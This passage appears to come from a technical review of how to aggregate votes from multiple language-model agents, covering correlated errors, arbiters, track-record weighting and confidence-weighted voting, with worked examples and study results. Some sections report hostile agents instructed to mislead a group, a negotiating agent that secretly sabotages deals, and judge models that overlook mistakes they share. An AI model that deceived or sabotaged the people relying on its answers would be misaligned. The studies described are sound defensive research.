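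On 1,000 items from the MNLI dataset, the nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the average model and 71.8% for the best one. In Kohli's simulation, independent voters with the same individual error patterns were right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although identifying the best model requires an answer key.

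Shared errors also make a unanimous vote less reliable. All nine models agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, while independent voters would have been wrong on about 0.02%. An arbiter that steps in only when agents disagree can't catch these errors. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average error correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

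A panel with a low effective number of voters can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels. Their average error correlation was 0.36, which made them equivalent to only about 2.6 independent voters, but the panel did better than each of its members.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found a much smaller gain. It tested 16 small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on deciding whether a student model's solution to a problem was correct. Each model saw the reference answer, which makes the job easier than arbitration usually is. The study then tried all ten panels of three that could be formed from the five best models. The best single model, Phi-4, scored 89.55% over 64,824 decisions, and voting added only 0.06 points, about half the standard error of a single score. Three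 voters with 89% accuracy and independent errors would have reached about 97%. Judging by the published scores, all five models came from two families, Phi-4 and Qwen3, so every panel included at least two models from the same family.

### What the effective number leaves out

The effective number measures how much the share of wrong votes varies, not how often the majority is wrong. In this example, two panels of three agents answer 1,000 questions with two options each. Every agent is right 70% of the time, and every pair has an error correlation of 0.2, so both panels have an effective number of 2.14.

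| Questions on which | Panel X | Panel Y |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents are right | 364 | 464 |
| Exactly one is wrong | 504 | 204 |
| Exactly two are wrong | 0 | 300 |
| All three are wrong | 132 | 32 |
| **The majority is right** | **868** | **668** |

Panel X does better than three independent agents would (78.4%), while Panel Y does worse than a single agent. Each panel has 504 disputed questions. In Panel X, the majority is right on all of them, so an arbiter could only lower the score. In Panel Y, even an arbiter that always sided with the lone dissenter would raise the number of correct answers by 96. To decide whether to use an arbiter, we therefore need the counts of correct majorities and outvoted correct answers, which we can't get from the average correlation.

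The measure also treats all wrong answers as the same, although wrong votes do less damage when they are split among several answers.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors using the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both had got wrong.

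| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42.3% |
| Same wrong answer if chosen at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |

Random choice would produce less agreement on HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options, compared with four on Helm. Every pair of models on HuggingFace, and 97.5% of pairs on Helm, agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random.

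Suppose that two of three agents are wrong and the third is right. If the two choose different wrong answers, the vote is a three-way tie, and the tie-break may still select the right answer. If they choose the same wrong answer, that answer wins two to one. At the average rates for HuggingFace, this would happen in about 42% of these cases, compared with 13% if mistakes were random.

Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two models from the same company agreed more often than otherwise similar pairs, by 6.6 points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added another 7.6 points on HuggingFace. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models did. Using only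 the best models on a panel therefore reduces the number of mistakes but makes the remaining ones more alike.

Good models may sometimes choose the same wrong answer because it is closer to the truth than the other wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues point out. They would also agree on a "wrong" answer if it were actually correct and the answer key had an error. But neither explanation fits the results on Helm for a Google model and one from the company Writer, which gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

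### Shared difficulty or shared training

Models can fail together without having learned the same mistake, because some questions are harder than others. Kohli's comparison with humans shows how large this effect can be. It draws ten labels for each item at random from those of the 100 annotators, so the simulated people err independently on any given item. Across the three datasets, the ten people count as only 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters, and differences between the items account for the whole loss. The nine models count as only 2.2 to 2.5, so hard questions alone don't seem to explain their shared errors.

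Estimates of how much models' errors overlap beyond what question difficulty explains vary widely. Kohli sorted the MNLI items into three levels of difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and found that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, or 13.5% with ten levels. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion from 27,842 questions. The median agreement between models, adjusted for chance, was 0.498. After adjusting for the difficulty of each question, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, which is practically zero. A separate test of ten models found a small remaining dependence between models from different families.

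The two studies measured difficulty differently, which may explain much of the conflict. Kohli's measure depends on what people find ambiguous, but a sentence that is clear to people can still confuse models, so adjusting for it probably removes too little of the shared error. Zinner used an item-response model, a method from educational testing, to infer each question's difficulty from which models answered it correctly. If all the models learned the same falsehood in training, they would all fail the question and the method would classify it as difficult, so this adjustment may remove too much. Both studies found that models often fail on the same questions, and these shared failures make a vote less accurate whether they come from difficulty or training.

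### AI reviewers and adjudicators

Most of these measurements come from short questions with fixed options. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer task requiring more judgement, the peer review of scientific papers. Eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as another human's did.

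But combining eight models helped much less than combining eight people would. The panel scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. Together, the eight reviews missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The shared errors persisted through the authors' rebuttal, the discussion among reviewers and the final decision. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity, but none both restored the reviewers' independence and improved the panel's scores.

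The final decision in peer review is the stage closest to arbitration, because a model reads several opinions and must choose one outcome. In a test of nine AI adjudicators described in a news report, Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), all nine contradicted the conference's real decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. In one case, all nine recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected after they read the AI reviews, but most recommended rejecting it after they read the human reviews.

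This comparison favours the human reviews because the conferences had used them to reach their decisions, so an adjudicator that reads them sees much of the evidence behind the outcome it has to match. The study also measures agreement with human judgements, not the quality of the papers, and its main count of missed weaknesses leaves out problems that only the models noticed. The results are therefore good evidence that AI reviewers differ from people in similar ways, but weaker evidence that the AI reviewers were wrong each time.

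### Arbiters that share the agents' mistakes

An arbiter may make the same mistakes as the agents, and its overall benchmark score can hide this. Suppose again that the agents disagree on 400 of 1,000 questions and that the majority is right on 260 of those. Two possible arbiters each answer 800 of the 1,000 questions correctly. The first resembles the agents, so it gets 570 of the 600 undisputed questions right but only 230 of the disputed ones. The second gets 510 of the undisputed questions right and 290 of the disputed ones. If the arbiter's answer replaces the majority's on disputed questions, the first lowers overall accuracy by three percentage points and the second raises it by three.

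Kim and colleagues show that a judge can miss a mistake it shares with the model it is judging. They graded each model on Helm against another model's answers instead of the answer key. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted any wrong answer it had also given. The effect was often strongest for models from its own company. The test compared only final answers, so it doesn't show whether a judge that also read the reasoning would have noticed the error.

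Choosing an arbiter from another developer should reduce the risk, but estimates of how much differ. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, about 0.44 against 0.39, and each of the three pairs with the most correlated errors combined models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. The gap may be larger in *SynthAVE* partly because it also varied the prompts, and one model is likely to make the same errors under two prompts.

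More recent models may be easier to combine. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found an average overlap of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding, which leaves many errors that one model makes and another could catch. The errors are still not independent. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, two independent models that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by about 5%.

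The three models also erred in different directions. On coding, GPT-5.4 was too strict and often treated optional steps as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. A strict arbiter might catch errors that lenient agents miss. On research reports, however, GPT-5.4 was among the lenient models, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting. An arbiter chosen for its strictness on one task may therefore be as lenient as the agents on another.

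## Weighting agents by their track record

Counting votes equally wastes information when one agent has a much better record than the others. Weighted voting gives each agent a trust score based on its record, adds up the scores of the agents behind each answer, and returns the answer with the highest total. How well this works depends on how the system turns a record into a score and on whether the record is accurate.

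### The best weights for known accuracies

Suppose again that a question has two options that are equally likely beforehand, and that the agents make mistakes independently. Each vote still multiplies the odds on its option by p / (1 − p), but p, the agent's accuracy, now differs from agent to agent.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each agent's vote has the weight:

w = log(p / (1 − p))

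The option with the larger total weight is more likely to be right, so no other rule that uses only the votes can do better. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) studied this problem for groups of people, such as the department heads of a firm, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. Shapley and Grofman derived the same weights in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*.

| Accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
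|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

An agent that is right half the time gets zero weight, since its vote is no better than a coin toss. An agent that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts in favour of the other option.

If three agents have accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the two weaker agents have a combined weight of 0.81, less than the strong agent's 2.20. The weighted vote therefore always follows the strong agent and is right 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a majority vote.

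The two rules give different answers only when both weaker agents oppose the strong one, which happens on 18% of questions. The probability that the strong agent is right and the others are wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 14.4%. The probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 3.6%. The strong agent is therefore right in 80% of these cases. The weighted vote recovers 75% of the outvoted correct answers and loses about 8% of the correct two-to-one majorities. The ratio of these rates is 9.75, well above the break-even ratio of 2.4 for these agents.

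Using accuracy itself as the weight would always return the majority answer here, because the weaker agents' combined weight of 1.2 exceeds the stronger agent's 0.9. The logarithm matters because an agent with 90% accuracy makes a quarter as many errors as one with 60% accuracy, so its vote is much stronger evidence.

Enough weaker agents can still outvote a strong one. An agent at 90% has a weight of 2.20. Five agents at 60% have a combined weight of 2.03, but six have 2.43, so six voting together should overrule the stronger agent. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the optimal weighted vote is more accurate than its best member unless that member's weight is at least as large as the combined weight of the others.

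They also extend the formula to questions with K options:

w = log((K − 1) × p / (1 − p))

Adding answer options helps the weaker agents in the example. With four options, the strong agent still outweighs the other two when they agree, by 3.30 to 3.01. With five, the two sides tie, and with ten, the weaker pair wins by 5.21 to 4.39. Two agents are unlikely to choose the same wrong answer out of nine by chance, so their agreement is good evidence. But this assumes that each agent's mistakes are independent of the others', and Kim and colleagues found that real models choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance.

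### Estimating accuracy from labelled questions

In practice, nobody knows an agent's exact accuracy. The simplest way to estimate it is to test the agent on questions with known answers, but small samples can give misleading weights. An agent with a true accuracy of 70% will typically score between 63.5% and 76.5% on 50 questions. Chance alone can therefore more than double its weight, from 0.55 at the lower end of that range to 1.18 at the upper end.

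The formula also breaks down for a perfect record. An agent that got all of 20 test questions right would receive an infinite weight and decide every future vote. A common remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer:

estimated accuracy = (right + 1) / (right + wrong + 2)

This gives an estimated accuracy of 21/22, or 95.5%, and a weight of 3.04. In reputation systems, this estimate is called a beta reputation because it is the mean of a beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible accuracy is given the record.

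A single accuracy figure can also hide a bias towards one answer. Suppose an agent checks whether solutions are correct, and approves 95% of the correct ones but also 50% of the incorrect ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 0.95 / 0.50, or 1.9, while its rejection divides them by 0.50 / 0.05, or 10. A lenient agent's rejection should therefore count for much more than its approval.

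### Estimating accuracy without the answers

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Its example was medical records, which contain mistakes, though the patient's true response may not be available to check them against.

The method usually starts from a rough guess, such as the majority answers. It then repeats two steps, which Toloka's *DawidSkene* documentation describes, until the estimates settle. The first step uses the current error rates to estimate how likely each possible answer to each question is to be right. The second uses those probabilities to update the error rates. Agents that often agree with the likely answers gain influence, which changes the likely answers in the next round.

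A simple case shows why agreement can reveal accuracy. On two-option questions, independent agents with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they agree on a share a of questions, then:

2a − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

In the example with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the strong agent agrees with each weaker one on 58% of questions, and the weaker two agree with each other on 52%. For these agreement rates a, the values of 2a − 1 are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the strong agent's two values and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is (2p − 1)², where p is the strong agent's accuracy. Assuming that the agents do better than chance, 2p − 1 is 0.8, so p is 90%. This calculation doesn't require an answer key.

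But the calculation also assumes that the agents err independently. Suppose the two weaker agents' errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli measured among nine models. They now agree on about 71% of questions, and because the calculation counts their shared errors as evidence of skill, it estimates their accuracy at 82% each and the strong agent's at just 62%. The weighted vote then follows the weaker pair whenever they agree, as a majority vote would, and is right about 72% of the time instead of 90%. In this example, any correlation above 0.125 makes the calculation rank the weaker agents above the strong one.

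### Rules that use how answers predict one another

Ai and colleagues also work without labels. They count how often an agent gives each answer when another agent gives a particular answer, and use these frequencies to judge which votes are informative.

Ai and colleagues start from surprising popularity, a rule that Prelec and colleagues proposed in 2017 for human crowds. It chooses the answer whose votes most exceed the number predicted from the other participants' answers. This can find the right answer when people underestimate how many others will give it. Ai and colleagues argue that language models have less of this bias, so their rule, inverse surprising popularity (ISP), predicts each agent's vote from the answers that the other agents did *not* give.

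In the ISP paper's example, two agents are always right and two toss a coin. If both coin-tossers pick the wrong option, the vote is tied at two to two. The perfect agents always agree, so if either had answered differently, the other would have too. ISP therefore predicts only about 1.67 votes for the right answer and 2.33 for the wrong one. The right answer gets two votes, more than predicted, so ISP picks it. Across all cases in the example, ISP is always right, majority voting with random tie-breaking is right 87.5% of the time, and surprising popularity is right 75% of the time.

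Ai and colleagues prove that, if the agents err independently and do at least as well as guessing, the right answer's expected lead over the average option's score is at least as large under ISP as under majority voting. This general guarantee is weaker than it may appear, because a larger expected lead doesn't have to mean more right answers. When all agents are equally accurate, for example, majority voting is already optimal, so ISP can't be right more often, even though the theorem gives it the larger expected lead.

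Two other algorithms, OW-L and OW-I, estimate the agents' accuracies and then apply the logarithmic weights. OW-L finds the accuracies that best reproduce the observed frequencies, much as in the agreement calculation above. OW-I estimates accuracies by treating the answers chosen by ISP as correct.

Ai and colleagues tested these rules with GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 on three tasks: predicting which of two responses people prefer (UltraFeedback), answering four-option knowledge questions (MMLU), and predicting which women will drop out of a telephone health programme run by the Indian non-profit ARMMAN. OW-L and OW-I scored identically.

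| | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.21% | 89.32% | 85.24% |
| ISP | 73.26% | 90.01% | 85.78% |
| OW-L and OW-I | 73.66% | 90.37% | 85.78% |
| Best single model | 73.14% | 91.02% | 85.32% |
| Share of questions disputed | 52.09% | 31.29% | 46.52% |
| OW gain on disputed questions (points) | 2.78 | 3.36 | 1.16 |

The gains are small, but OW-L beat the majority vote in 47 of 48 combinations of models and tasks, with the largest improvements in groups with weaker models. On MMLU, though, GPT-4o alone did better than any of the rules. Ai and colleagues leave the best single model out of their comparison because finding it requires labels, but a modest labelled sample would often be enough to identify it.

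Many of the gains probably come from ties. If four agents have similar accuracies, none can outweigh the other three, so on a two-option question the weights matter only when the vote is two to two. Another test on MMLU fits this explanation. It used only questions on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong answer, so the right answer could at best tie. The majority vote scored 17.23% and the OW rules 24.79%. An odd number of agents would leave less room for this improvement.

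The estimated weights also perform worse than correct weights would in theory. With correct weights and independent errors, adding a weaker agent can never lower accuracy, because the rule can give its vote very little weight. But when Ai and colleagues used all eight of their models, including four weaker ones, OW-L scored 72.44% on UltraFeedback, 1.2 points less than with the four strong models, and it also did worse on the other two tasks.

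### Discounting judges that agree too often

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, try to learn both how accurate each model is and which models share errors. Like Kohli's judges, their models are agents in our sense, and each votes yes or no. An Ising model gives each pair of agents a number for how strongly they tend to vote together.

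If xⱼ is 1 when model j votes yes and 0 when it votes no, the log-odds of yes are:

b + Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ bⱼₖxⱼxₖ

The first sum is an ordinary weighted vote. The second adds a term for each pair of models that both vote yes. If two models often approve the same bad answers, their pair term can be negative, so their joint approval counts for less than two separate approvals. In a simpler version, the models' tendency to vote together is the same whether the right answer is yes or no. The pair terms then cancel, leaving a weighted vote whose weights account for this tendency.

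A formula that treats voters as independent can be badly wrong even when it uses each voter's true error rates. In one constructed example with three voters, two of them agree on 93% of items. For one combination of votes, the formula puts the probability of yes at 97%, when the correct probability is 4%. But that combination comes up on only about one item in 400, and the two similar voters are wrong more often than they are right. Over all combinations, the published probabilities imply an accuracy of 86.2% for the best rule and 83.8% for the formula, so the formula loses only 2.4 percentage points of accuracy despite its large error on that one combination.

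In other cases, adding voters doesn't help the independent formula. Suppose voters nearly always reach a strong consensus when the right answer is yes, though sometimes for the wrong answer, and split more evenly when the right answer is no. A nearly unanimous no is then evidence for yes, so a rule that uses the strength of the consensus can overturn even a unanimous vote. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that, under conditions like these, such a rule approaches perfect accuracy as the panel grows, while the independent formula keeps making a fixed share of errors.

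Amazon Science's August 2026 post *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* gives results for ten models on three yes-or-no tasks. The models judged whether a passage was relevant to a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate. All the weights came from unlabelled votes.

| | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Best dependence-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
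| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

The post's figure of a 9% to 14% improvement over the weighted vote is relative. The absolute improvement is 6.9 to 9.8 percentage points.

These gains are much larger than Kohli found possible with established aggregation methods, which closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and independent voters, even with access to the correct answers. On MNLI, where the gap was about 22 points, that would be a gain of less than 2.5 points.

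The errors on the Amazon tasks may have been easier to correct. About half the summaries were wrong, so the plain vote's 56.1% was close to guessing. The better rule reached 80.6% with the same votes, so they must have contained useful information that simple counting missed. The models may have shared a bias towards one answer, which a rule can correct by requiring more votes for that answer. Shared ignorance is harder to fix because no weighting can extract information that the votes don't contain.

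The method also needs a lot of data. For ten models, the most flexible version must estimate 111 numbers, compared with 21 if the models are independent. In the published experiments with six models, the largest training sets had between 1,000 and 3,000 items. The method is therefore better suited to a system that asks the same kind of question thousands of times than to one that handles a few varied questions.

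### Trust scores that change after every answer

The methods so far calculate weights from a batch of past answers. The system in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) updates them after every question. It is meant to work even when some agents try to make the group give a wrong answer.

Each agent starts with a credibility score of 0.5. After the group answers, the system gives the answer a reward r between −1 and 1, and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The score then changes as follows:

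new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × r)

Here η is a learning rate that controls how fast scores change. With η at 0.1 and a contribution of 0.4, a fully rewarded answer would raise an agent's score from 0.50 to 0.52, and a fully penalised one would lower it to 0.48. If an agent contributed little to a bad answer, its score falls only slightly.

If the agents work separately, the system can calculate each agent's contribution as its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. The system compares the reward with and without the agent's answer for every possible subgroup of the other agents, then averages the differences. If the agents talk to one another, this would require rerunning the discussion for every subgroup, so a language model reads the conversation and estimates the contributions instead.

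The system can then represent each answer as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, average the lists, weighting each by its agent's score, and return the answer closest to that average. Or it can give the answers and scores to a coordinator, a language model that writes the final answer.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly tested groups of five small models, three of which had instructions to mislead the others. Showing the scores to the coordinator usually helped. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, for example, it raised accuracy from 65% to 75.5%. The main exception was Mistral-7B on open-ended research questions, where accuracy fell by 7 points in one setup.

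The scored coordinator beat majority voting on mathematics and statistics questions from MMLU but lost to it on GSM8K. These comparisons used only 100 questions, so moderate differences could be due to chance. Majority voting did surprisingly well for a group with a hostile majority, partly because some hostile agents switched to the right answer during the discussion.

### Adding a check of the current answer

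If a system relies only on past performance, hostile agents may earn trust by answering well and then misuse it, or they may act as a group. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to limit both problems by checking the current answer as well as the agent's history.

MiniRep estimates the quality of each answer from its agreement with the other answers and an assessment by a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Agents built on the same model count as one source of agreement. A separate classifier checks for signs of manipulation. The system then adjusts each agent's historical weight, limits the total weight of agents that share a model, and selects a subset of agents for the final weighted vote. After the vote, it uses the same evidence to update the agents' records.

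On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, MiniRep scored 66.75% without hostile agents, compared with 59.25% for the best alternative. With hostile agents, it averaged 61.95%, compared with 54.37% for the best alternative. The alternatives included a plain majority vote and several older reputation systems. MiniRep beat all of them in 84 of 112 hostile conditions, including all 28 with ten agents built on different models.

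MiniRep's results on the other tasks, labelling emotions and writing code, were less clear. Across the three benchmarks, it had the highest average under attack on three of the four measures, but its results without hostile agents were mixed. MiniRep also inspects each answer before voting, so it is unclear how much of the gains come from the track record. Its lead on MATH without hostile agents may come largely from that inspection.

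### When a track record misleads

A new agent has no record, so its first weight is a guess. Under the logarithmic formula, an assumed accuracy of 50% would give it no influence on two-option questions. Assuming the group's average accuracy would instead give an untested agent a normal vote. A system with labelled questions can avoid guessing by testing the agent first. For a changing group without a central record, *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each agent keep its own estimates of the others' reliability. Those estimates also take time to become useful.

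An agent's skill can vary by task, so an overall record can be misleading. Suppose one agent is right on 90% of mathematics questions and 50% of legal ones, and another has the opposite strengths. If the test set contains equal numbers of each, both have an overall accuracy of 70% and receive the same weight. When they disagree on a two-option mathematics question, their votes tie, even though the first agent is much more likely to be right.

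Separate weights for each subject would fix this example but leave less data for each estimate. With 200 labelled questions, the standard error for an agent at 70% accuracy is about 3 points. If those questions are split equally among ten subjects, it rises to about 10 points within each subject. An even finer-grained method uses the agent's confidence to set a new weight for every question.

A more serious problem arises when the system learns from its own decisions, because it can reward agents for sharing its mistakes. Suppose that an arbiter is right 80% of the time on two-option questions and scores agents by how often they agree with it. An agent that makes exactly the same mistakes would get a perfect score with only 80% accuracy. An independent agent with 90% accuracy would agree with the arbiter on just 74% of questions (72% when both are right and 2% when both are wrong). The better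 agent would lose influence, and the arbiter's mistakes would become harder to correct.

Ebrahimi and colleagues found that a poor evaluator can greatly lower accuracy. They normally used GPT-4o mini to judge the group's answers and each agent's contribution. Replacing it with the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B lowered Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K by 54%. Even GPT-4o mini judged code poorly. On 50 programming problems, a single agent scored 32% before any discussion, while the scored system reached at most 16% after discussion. They point out that a more capable evaluator might help, but giving that model the task directly might then be simpler.

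### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

An accurate trust score has no effect if the deciding model doesn't use it well. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, October 2026) tested this in repeated negotiations. Five agents discussed projects with five issues, such as budget and location, and a deal needed the support of four. One agent secretly wanted the talks to fail. After each game, the others updated their trust in one another and carried only these scores into the next game.

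The agents identified the saboteur within a few games. They did so reliably in every condition with beta reputation, in which a formula calculated the trust score from the model's reports of good and bad behaviour. But trust scores didn't significantly increase the number of agreements unless the agents also had instructions on how to use the scores. With instructions, the agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points.

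Sarker and colleagues call the lost potential the trust-agreement gap, the difference between the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its trust scores under the best possible instructions and the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can test every possible instruction, but any instruction that raises the agreement rate gives a minimum size for the gap. For example, if a model with the same trust scores agreed in 60% of games without guidance and 75% with it, the gap would be at least 15 percentage points.

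An agent may accept a deal that is worse for it than no deal, so more agreements aren't always better. Negotiations also have no answer key, so the effect may be a different size in question answering. The result is relevant to systems like Ebrahimi and colleagues', in which a coordinator sees the scores and decides how to use them. In a weighted vote, by contrast, software applies the weights, so a low score always reduces an agent's influence.

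## Weighting answers by confidence

Confidence is an estimate of the probability that a particular answer is right. Unlike a trust score, it can be high when an agent with a poor record finds a question easy, or low when a good agent has to guess. If confidence tracks these differences, a weighted vote can use it to select correct answers that would lose an unweighted vote.

Weighting by confidence doesn't require a record of an agent's past performance, so it works for a new agent. But the confidence estimate usually comes from the same model that gave the answer, and that model may assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

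### Measuring confidence

The simplest way to measure confidence is to ask. The agent rates its answer from 0 to 100, and the system divides by 100:

c = stated score / 100

Any model can be asked to state its confidence, but the scores may contain little information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. However, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found an estimate of accuracy in models' internal activations that their stated confidence didn't reflect. Steering the stated confidence towards that estimate improved calibration four- to sevenfold, but this requires access to the model's internals.

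Another method uses the probabilities the model gives to the tokens it writes. If a response has n tokens, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities given the preceding text, then:

c = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Taking the nth root of the product of a response's n token probabilities keeps long responses from scoring lower just because their product has more factors. A high score means that the model assigned high probabilities to the tokens, but the answer can still be wrong, for example when a routine calculation starts from a wrong assumption.

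The third method, P(True), shows the model its own solution and asks whether it is right, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The system then reads the probability of a 1:

c = P("1" | question, reasoning, answer, request for a rating)

Two solutions with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.75 would probably both get a 1 if the model simply stated its rating, but P(True) preserves the difference.

### How calibration can change the winner

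Suppose three agents choose between two options and err independently. Two answer A with a confidence of 0.6 each, and the third answers B with 0.9. The logarithmic weights from the previous section apply here, with each agent's confidence in place of its overall accuracy.

| Rule | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 2 | 1 | A |
| Confidence as the weight | 1.2 | 0.9 | A |
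| Log-odds | 0.81 | 2.20 | B |
| Log-odds, with 0.9 corrected to 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.62 | A |

B is the better choice if the third agent's answers at 0.9 confidence are right more than about 69% of the time, because the two votes for A have combined odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1. So B is better if those answers are right 90% of the time, as the stated confidence implies, but A is better if they are right only 65% of the time.

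Calibration is the match between confidence and how often answers at that confidence are right. To measure it, researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of each confidence by a number T, chosen using questions with known answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that Gemma 3 12B needed a T of 3.3 on two-option questions about latitude. This T lowers a raw confidence of 90% to 66%, which is enough to change the winner in the example.

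### ReConcile's corrected weights

An early system, described by Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) in *ReConcile*, tried to correct for overconfidence. ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 discussed each question for up to three rounds and stated their confidence. Because the models' scores were nearly always high, the system replaced them with more widely spaced weights:

| Stated confidence | Weight |
|---|---|
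| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to just under 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.6 but under 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or lower | 0.1 |

Chen and colleagues called this recalibration, but they chose the weights by comparing several sets and used the same weights for every model and task. In the example above, B would win by 0.8 to 0.2 even if the third agent were right only 65% of the time when it reported a confidence of 0.9.

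On 100 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, ReConcile's weighted vote scored 79.0%, the majority vote 77.1% and the most confident agent's answer 74.7%. Weighting therefore gained about two questions over majority voting. A debate between copies of ChatGPT scored 66.7%, so most of ReConcile's advantage over that debate must have come from something other than the weights. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) cites ReConcile as a case where using different model families was the main source of improvement.

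### CISC and comparisons within a question

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, tested confidence weights on a much larger scale. Their method, confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), samples several solutions from one model and gives solution i the weight:

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σ exp(cⱼ / T)

The sum runs over all the solutions to the question. A very large T makes the weights nearly equal, so CISC becomes an unweighted majority vote, while with a very small T the most confident solution determines the answer. In the example with confidences of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, B wins if T is below about 0.43. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose T for each model and confidence measure using 10% of the questions.

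The tests covered nine open models, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, two mathematics benchmarks and a set of varied reasoning tasks. The table shows averages over all models and benchmarks. The gains are relative, so a 1.1% gain would raise an accuracy of 70% to about 70.8%. The last column gives the number of samples a plain vote needed to match CISC with ten samples.

| Confidence measure | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination | Gain with 5 samples | Gain with 10 samples | Plain-vote samples needed |
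|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated, 0–100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 14.4 |
| Token probabilities | 0.090 | 59.0% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 18.6 |

The best-calibrated measure of confidence helped weighted voting least. This can happen when confidence varies only between questions. For example, a model that is right on 90% of its attempts at easy questions and 60% of its attempts at hard ones is perfectly calibrated if it reports 0.9 for every easy answer and 0.6 for every hard one. But all its answers to any one question then have the same weight, so the weighted vote is the same as a majority vote.

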